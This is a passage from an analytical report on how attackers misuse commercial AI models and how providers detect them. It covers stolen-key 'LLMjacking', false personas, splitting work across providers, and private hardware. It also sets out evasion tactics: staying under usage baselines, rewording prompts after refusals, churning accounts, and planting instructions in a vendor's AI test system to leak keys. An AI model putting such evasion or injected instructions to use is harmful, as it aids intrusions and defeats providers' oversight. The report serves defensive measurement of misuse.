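The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014 used stolen keys in all these ways. One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. The affiliates also took AI keys during several break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit. The French-speaking affiliate also kept working on a shop for stolen payment cards that posed as a French police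 website.

GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political parties, relied entirely on stolen keys for a month. The criminals behind GTG-50020 targeted AI companies to steal keys. They had previously attacked hotel booking and financial platforms, and after stealing about 26 gigabytes from one victim, they sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. They then planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system that made it reveal the vendor's keys for several providers' models. From then on, they used the vendor's keys instead of their own to attack the vendor and unrelated targets.

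In about four days, GTG-50020 tried similar attacks on roughly thirty AI companies. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed. The keys it stole came from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic's own systems.

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes how this had become a large criminal business by November 2026. Mandiant had responded to several cases that year in the Americas and Asia Pacific. In some, charges passed $100,000 in a day or reached as much as $1 million before the attackers lost access. According to Help Net Security, a threat actor supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one victim owing nearly $1 million.

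Heavy use of a key alerts its owner, so an attacker has to choose between more computing power and better cover. Suppose a company normally sends 20,000 requests a day, give or take 10%. An attacker who adds 1,000 a day stays within the normal variation and could send 21,000 in three weeks. A reseller who wanted to send 500,000 a day at that rate per key would need 500 such keys. A spy can work with a few keys, but a reseller with that volume has to keep finding new ones or use each one until somebody notices.

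An attacker who uses a stolen key at low volume can hide both their identity and how active they are. The remaining sign of misuse is the difference between the attacker's work and the owner's. In several of Mandiant's cases, this difference was even clearer because the victim's AI services had been off until the attackers turned them on.

Resold traffic can stand out too. In May 2026, CrowdStrike saw an attacker send nearly 200,000 requests through a hijacked cloud account in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that the requests varied in size and used several models and regions, as if many customers were sharing the account. A large company might produce a similar mixture, but probably not within minutes of first gaining access to the models.

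Some attackers respond to usage limits by switching accounts inside the victim's cloud. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the victim's bill. This weakens per-account limits, but the cloud provider can still add up the whole company's charges and notice the rapid turnover of accounts.

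Owners can help because they know what they use their keys for. But an owner who checks only the total cost may miss a careful attacker. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that an attacker who doesn't use an extremely large number of tokens might go unnoticed.

### Claiming a legitimate purpose

Malicious users have also learned to present their requests as legitimate work. UNC2814, another suspected China-linked group, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert on particular kinds of software. Google Threat Intelligence Group says these invented scenarios supported UNC2814's search for flaws in routers and file-transfer software. APT31, MUDDYCOAST and GTG-1002 used similar scenarios.

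A plausible story makes it harder to judge a user's intent from a single prompt. Writing one takes almost no effort, since the model can't check whether the user has a client or a supervisor. But the story has to stay believable as the work continues. A supposed auditor who attacks systems in several countries and never mentions a contract becomes less convincing over time, although independent researchers often work without contracts. If the operator pastes the same story into many accounts, the developer can also use it to link them.

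A user's response to an objection or refusal can provide further evidence of intent. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and kept the scoring. Anthropic also describes a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to attributing the material to anonymous sources. In both cases, the earlier request shows the purpose of the revised one. An operator could remove that evidence by starting over in a new account, but would then have to supply the background again.

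Verification programs like Anthropic's make lying harder, but only for capabilities that the provider restricts to approved users. An attacker can still ask for ordinary programming help without applying.

### Dividing work among providers

Google found one group of suspected Chinese spies switching among Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write code for attacks, draft phishing messages and fix errors, according to Help Net Security. Another group, GTG-50029, had agents check findings from different models. Neither group necessarily used several models to avoid detection. Programmers often switch models when one fails at a task, and a second model may catch the first one's mistakes.

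Whatever an operator's reason for using several providers, each provider sees only part of the operation. The operator has to keep several accounts and move information between them, but software can make this easy.

Dividing the work also gives more companies a chance to notice it. Suppose one provider would have a 60% chance of detecting the whole operation. If the operator divides it among three providers and each has a 20% chance of detecting its part, the chance that at least one succeeds is

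1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 49%.

If each of the three providers has a 30% chance of detecting the operator, the chance that at least one does is 66%, and dividing the work among them has made detection more likely. These hypothetical figures assume that the three detections are independent. They also cover only the first detection. If the provider that notices bans the operator's account and tells nobody, the operator can still use the other two.

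If AI providers don't share information, an operator can divide work among them by task and lose only one part of the operation at a time. If they do share it, they can connect requests that look harmless separately. The most important information to share is whatever appears in every part of the work, such as a target's name or part of a private program.

### Moving to private or hijacked machines

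When an operator runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the AI developer has no conversations to examine. The attacks still leave traces on victims' networks, and investigators may find the model's records if they get access to the server. The operator has to pay for hardware and may have to accept a weaker model.

Some attackers made their victims pay for the hardware as well. ITmedia describes a Mandiant investigation of an intruder who got into a company's Google Cloud systems with an access token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder switched on Gemini, installed software that made AI services reachable from outside, and requested a larger quota of graphics processors. The intruder then ran several large computers at the company's expense, and also had an AI system search the company's data.

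Google could have had a record of the Gemini requests in this case, but not of conversations with any other model the intruder ran on the rented processors. The remaining evidence was in the cloud account, where unexpected requests for graphics processors, newly public services and a rising bill can reveal an intruder even if nobody can read the prompts.

Companies sometimes leave a model open to the internet without a password, so attackers can use it without breaking in. In June 2026, Sysdig reported that someone had used an exposed model to power an automated attack tool. IT Brew says that Sysdig saw the tool being tested but did not see it used against another organization. Google has also seen attackers scan for exposed servers and install their own models on them.

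Resellers also use exposed systems. Pillar Security researchers set up decoys and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. They traced some of the attacks to a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40–60%. The sessions are evidence that attackers were looking for exposed systems, but they don't measure how many real companies the attackers found.

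Commercial models evidently remain useful to many criminals. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that sellers have passed off jailbroken public models as attack tools they had built themselves. Their customers may believe they have escaped an AI company's monitoring when the company is still processing their requests.

### Testing the Pyramid of Pain

Bianco's pyramid predicts that attackers will start by replacing low-level indicators, which takes little effort, and will change their working methods last. The table uses the version of the pyramid adapted to AI accounts to compare that prediction with the six kinds of change.

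| Change | What the operator replaces | Place in the adapted pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts in bulk | Accounts, email addresses and phone numbers | Near the bottom |
| Using a relay or reseller | Network address and often the account and payment details | Bottom three levels |
| Using a stolen key | Account, payment details and sometimes visible habits of use | Up to the fourth level |
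| Claiming a legitimate purpose | The wording of prompts | The level of tools, though it costs almost nothing |
| Dividing work among providers | Part of what each provider can see | None |
| Using private or hijacked machines | The provider's view of the work | None |

The first three changes fit the prediction, but they also show a weakness in the pyramid. It ranks each indicator separately, although attackers can replace several with one purchase. Subscribing to a reseller can change the account, network address and payment details together, and if the reseller mixes the buyer's requests with other people's, that also hides the buyer's working hours. The lower four levels may therefore protect a provider much less than they would if attackers had to replace each indicator separately.

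Invented purposes don't fit well, because prompt templates are on the same level as code but are much easier to rewrite. Dividing the work and moving to private machines don't fit at all. An operator who does either can keep the same tools and methods, because the provider no longer sees enough to recognize them.

Malicious users still break into victims' systems in mostly the same ways. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its cyber cases depended on an entirely novel technique, and lists familiar ones such as phishing, stolen credentials and devices that hadn't been updated. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly exploit known problems, but faster and on a larger scale.

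The same article describes one exception, in which suspected North Korean attackers changed Claude Code's settings on victims' computers so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor. Tricking a trusted program into running malicious code was an old method, but using Claude Code's settings to do it was new.

The procedures changed much more. Attackers who once asked a model for advice now have agents scan networks, write code and sort stolen data. This change is at the top of the pyramid, but speed and lower labor costs are enough to explain it. The returning Stop News operators switched from making images to producing text and video but kept their old outlets.

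Automation seems to make some further changes easier, because agents can quickly replace tools and adapt a known method. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt malware that security products had detected, and agents in another attack changed network addresses without an operator's help. GTG-50020 repeated one successful method against about thirty companies with only small adjustments. Anthropic's cyber cases include no example of agents redesigning an entire operation after a ban.

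Written instructions could make even that easier. Anthropic found influence operators who kept their doctrine in text files and reused it almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Until somebody rewrites such a file, investigators can find the same long text in every session, which is stronger evidence than the habits of individual employees. A new file also needs testing, and if the operators test it on a commercial model, the provider may see both the old and new versions.

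Attackers can change their instructions more easily than their goals. The hacktivist could have used a new key and new code every day, but would still have needed to look for people connected with the same political movement. A provider that notices this can link the sessions, but it may need several weeks of requests to be sure, and an attacker can do a lot of damage in that time.

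## How much the published reports can prove

Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the companies that banned the accounts. Those companies want to look vigilant, and a story about a dangerous user can advertise how capable their model is. Readers have to judge three claims separately: that the reported cases happened, that they are typical of misuse in general, and that detecting malicious users reduces harm. Even if a victim confirmed every detail of a break-in, readers still wouldn't know whether other attackers work the same way or whether banning the accounts protected anybody.

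### Which cases the public sees

A case reaches the public only if a company detects it, investigates it and decides to publish it. Anthropic chose notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report. Guru and colleagues chose banned accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. That choice probably raised their median of 16 techniques per account, because someone who asked for one phishing email and never came back would have left little to match.

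No developer reports how many operators it missed, so the published reports can show that a kind of attack has happened, but not how common it is. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that such reports would offer only a brief view of misuse, because attackers would be running their own models within a year. Developers were still finding plenty of cases in 2026, so he was at least partly wrong. But attackers who did switch to their own models left no further conversations for developers to find, so the published cases can't show how many switched.

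Selection can also create a trend. In the hypothetical example below, the number of malicious accounts is the same in both halves of a year, and the only change is that the developer gets better at catching the higher-risk ones.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk accounts that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk accounts that exist | 500 | 500 |
| Low-risk accounts caught | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
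| Higher-risk accounts caught | 100 (20%) | 250 (50%) |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33% | 56% |

These percentages match the rise that Guru and colleagues found among Anthropic's banned accounts. They concede that better detection may have contributed. As evidence that attackers really changed, they cite the increased use of Claude inside victims' networks, but that increase could also come from a detector that had become better at recognizing such conduct. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it had improved its classifiers for cyberattacks after GTG-1002, and November fell in the second half of the study. The real increase could be anywhere from zero to more than the published figure. Anthropic could narrow that range by running the same version of its detectors over the records from both halves, if it still has those records.

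### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002 contained no indicators of compromise and didn't name the security tools that the attackers had connected to Claude. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that outsiders could hardly check the report and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist called djnn, who listed details that reports of this kind usually include, such as domain names, file hashes and ATT&CK techniques. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that, without such details, other organizations couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them.

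Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic competes with the makers of those models, so it could benefit from such rules, but that doesn't show that it exaggerated this case. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave the company credit for disclosing the attacks. She still wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the model's work was.

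Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Those recipients could search their networks for those indicators, but a small manufacturer without an agreement could not. SC Media also pointed out in Anthropic's favor that victims may need to finish their own investigations before speaking, and that governments have to coordinate before publicly blaming another state.

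Publishing indicators would have settled only part of the dispute. Hashes of public hacking tools also match the copies that penetration testers use. The attackers' network addresses would have been more useful, because victims could have searched old records for them to confirm the attacks. But addresses can't show that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, an estimate based on Anthropic's own logs. To check it, outsiders would need prompts, code and examples of failures, which Anthropic could show to a trusted reviewer without publishing.

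Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework around Claude was the hardest part of the operation and that people had to do it. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. Anthropic's percentage covers tactical work during the attacks, so readers could easily overlook the labor of preparing them.

The public evidence for Chinese sponsorship is similarly incomplete. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that fit the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. He said he couldn't disclose everything. The infrastructure overlaps could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't examine them. The working hours are easier to assess, but they would fit almost any office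 in China, so they do little to show state sponsorship.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that it wanted to be noticed. That is possible, but Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all reported other China-linked groups using American models, so the choice of Claude is weak evidence that the attackers wanted to be noticed or that China did not sponsor them.

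### What Anthropic disclosed later

Guru and colleagues added some technical detail in June 2026. They reported that GTG-1002 had run Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools, and named several of the group's 30 ATT&CK techniques. They also wrote that GTG-1002 had compromised critical infrastructure. In the November report, the confirmed high-value targets included major technology companies and government agencies, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a new finding or a new label for the same victims.

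Anthropic's September 2026 report listed malware names for GTG-20006, and network addresses or other indicators for several criminal groups and the hacktivist. A company can compare these with its own records, which it couldn't do with the GTG-1002 report. Readers still have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the users asked Claude to do and how much Claude contributed.

### Outside evidence for the hotel attacks

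The hotel WiFi attacks offer the best check on Anthropic's account of GTG-20006, because two security teams described them before Anthropic did. Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues reported on them for the security company ReliaQuest in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* on 23 July 2026, and Microsoft followed with *CaptiveCrunch* on 31 July. The attacker changed how a venue's WiFi looked up web addresses, so guests trying to reach a normal website could land on the attacker's servers.

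| | Capraro and colleagues | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the hotel attacks | June 2026 or earlier | Early May 2026 | Not given |
| How the attackers got in | Perhaps exposed management pages and weak passwords | Perhaps services shared by many venues | Stolen administrator credentials at companies that run hotel WiFi |
| Likely group | Not named, but methods resemble APT28's | A branch of Midnight Blizzard | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard |
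| Attackers' use of AI | Not mentioned | A significant portion of the operations | Every stage |

Capraro and colleagues provide strong evidence that somebody was attacking guests this way. They published network addresses and domains, and saw compromised WiFi equipment in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. Anthropic's account also fits Microsoft's suspicion that the attackers had access to a shared service, since breaking into one WiFi company could expose many hotels.

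The malware is another link between the two companies' reports. Anthropic's list for GTG-20006 includes a program called CloudSyncSvc. Microsoft describes malware that installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service", and a control panel called "CloudSync Console". Both companies also describe malware that stops the victim's computer from getting new detection signatures, so they were probably looking at the same toolkit. But Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for help with its investigation, so its report and Anthropic's are not fully independent.

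The outside evidence for the group's identity is weaker. Capraro and colleagues noticed similarities to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, but found no shared infrastructure or code and didn't attribute the attacks. Microsoft acknowledged similarities to an earlier APT28 campaign but attributed the hotel attacks to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

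The claim that the attackers used AI has the least independent support. Microsoft noticed unusually detailed comments in one malicious script and thought a model might have helped write it, but people also write detailed comments. Microsoft's broader statement about AI may draw on the developers' records, so it may not be independent evidence.

The strength of the evidence varies just as much in other cases. Ukraine's computer emergency team found PROMPTSTEAL in real attacks and published its own analysis, which is strong evidence that the malware was in use. In the Central African radio station case, researchers at All Eyes on Wagner supplied both the tip and the outside confirmation, so these don't count as two separate sources.

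### How quickly developers stop an operation

Developers rarely publish the dates needed to compare how quickly they stop misuse. The most important measure is the time from the first misuse to the end of the operator's access, but the available figures cover different parts of that period.

| Case | Published or implied time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Up to two weeks | First confirmed attack to detection |
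| GTG-1002 | Ten days | Investigation and bans after detection |
| Extraction of OpenAI's hidden reasoning | About four days | First day of the reported requests to full disruption |
| GTG-50029 | A month | Use of stolen keys |
| GTG-54002 | Probably three months or more | Registration of fake news sites to the earliest possible ban |

The two-week figure for GTG-1002 comes from the training organization SANS's account of a US House hearing, and SANS considers two weeks fast. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, so some accounts may have stayed active for more than three weeks after the attacks began, although Anthropic banned others sooner. The estimate for GTG-54002, the French agency's network, is rougher. Its operators registered their sites in mid-2025 but may not have started using Claude right away, and Anthropic's September 2026 report covers disruptions from December 2025 onward.

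Developers can evidently stop some campaigns within days but take weeks or months to stop others. Even the fastest of these responses would have been too slow to stop the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, whose takeover took three hours.

Averages based on published cases would also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten operations begin on the same day. A developer finds four of them after two weeks, and the other six are still running a year later. The average detection time in the published cases would be two weeks, even though most of the operations had not been detected.

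A fast ban reduces harm only if the operator can't easily continue without the account. The GTG-20006 case could have provided some evidence, because Microsoft was still describing the hotel attacks as ongoing on 31 July. If Anthropic had already banned the group, the campaign continued without Claude. If Anthropic hadn't, the group may have had access for months, since Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted phishing to February. Anthropic didn't publish the date of the bans, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

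### Costs to legitimate users

Wrongful bans also affect the published statistics. Guru and colleagues drew their 832 accounts from bans that followed automated detection as well as human investigations. If any belonged to authorized penetration testers, the study counted those testers as threat actors. Their accounts might even have scored as high-risk, because testers use many of the same techniques inside networks as attackers do.

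Anthropic's verification program should prevent some of these mistakes, but only for people who know about it and qualify. Appeals are another safeguard, but a developer may not want to reveal which signal led to a ban, and an honest user can't easily rebut evidence they haven't seen.

Successful appeals also undercount wrongful bans. If a developer bans 1,000 accounts, receives 50 appeals and reverses 10 of its decisions, at least 1% of the bans were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because some innocent users will move to another model instead of appealing.

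Monitoring also affects users who keep their accounts. To compare conduct over time, developers have to store conversations or data derived from them. If an operator leaves one recognizable clue every ten days, a developer that keeps conversations for 30 days has about three clues to compare. Keeping conversations for a year would provide about 36, but would also expose a year of innocent people's conversations to theft, legal demands or unnecessary reading by staff.

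Human reviewers can learn a great deal about someone. Anthropic's investigators learned about the studies and job applications of members of GTG-10007, and a reviewer who opened an innocent user's account by mistake might learn just as much. Some people don't even know they are using the model, such as the Moonshot and DeepSeek customers whose requests went secretly to Claude, according to CyberScoop's account of Anthropic's findings. They had no reason to expect that Anthropic's staff might read their conversations.

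### Customers whom investigators may not see

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't retain their conversations. A classifier or probe can still score a request while the model processes it, but investigators can't later summarize the conversation, group it with others or search it for a newly discovered malicious prompt. Clio, for example, excludes these customers. A developer might keep a score or a numerical fingerprint if the contract permits, but investigators would find it harder to check a suspicion without the text.

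It's also unclear whether the study by Guru and colleagues covers any customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, such as Amazon's or Google's. They calculated their risk scores from activity on Claude Code and Anthropic's chat service and API, and don't mention customers of other platforms.

The company that runs the service may have records that the model's developer lacks. Microsoft investigated Storm-2139's misuse of OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Hugging Face handled PROMPTSTEAL's requests to Alibaba's model. Whether anyone notices misuse depends partly on the service company's monitoring, the customer's contract and any arrangement with the developer. A developer could make its statistics much easier to interpret by stating what share of its model's use its investigators can search and how long they can search it.

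### Measurements that would settle more

Developers could measure how much they miss by planting test accounts. A separate team would run simulated operations against computers it owned, without telling the investigators which accounts were tests. If investigators found 14 of 20 operations, the detection rate would be 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. With 140 of 200, the range would narrow to about 63–76%. The team should also plant accounts that do legitimate security work, to measure wrongful bans as well. The results would apply only to the kinds of conduct the testers thought to imitate.

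Independent auditors could check a random sample of bans to estimate how many were mistaken. Finding malicious accounts that the provider missed would be much harder with random sampling because they are rare. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen accounts and found nothing malicious, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all accounts were malicious. For a provider with 10 million accounts, that would still allow for almost 10,000 malicious ones. Auditors would learn more by concentrating on accounts that came close to triggering an alarm, while also reading some random ones to look for methods that the detectors don't recognize.

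Companies could also compare whom they caught. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one company finds *n*₁ operators, another finds *n*₂ and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one company finds 80 operators, another finds 60, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 200. Together the companies have found 116, so they have missed about 84. The estimate assumes that each company found its operators independently and that every operator used both companies' models.

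Each company would have to leave out of its count any operator it found only through the other's tips. If the second company found 12 of the 24 shared operators this way, its independent total would be 48, with 12 matches. The estimate would rise to 320, of whom the companies had missed 204. Operators who use only one company's model would make the estimate too high, because they can never appear on both lists.

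It is harder to measure whether detection reduces harm. A developer could apply a new spam detector to a random half of its accounts a few weeks before the rest, then compare how much spam from each half appeared on public websites. It couldn't responsibly delay protection against break-ins for an experiment, so for those it could publish the date of each ban and ask victims and security companies whether the same attacks continued afterward.
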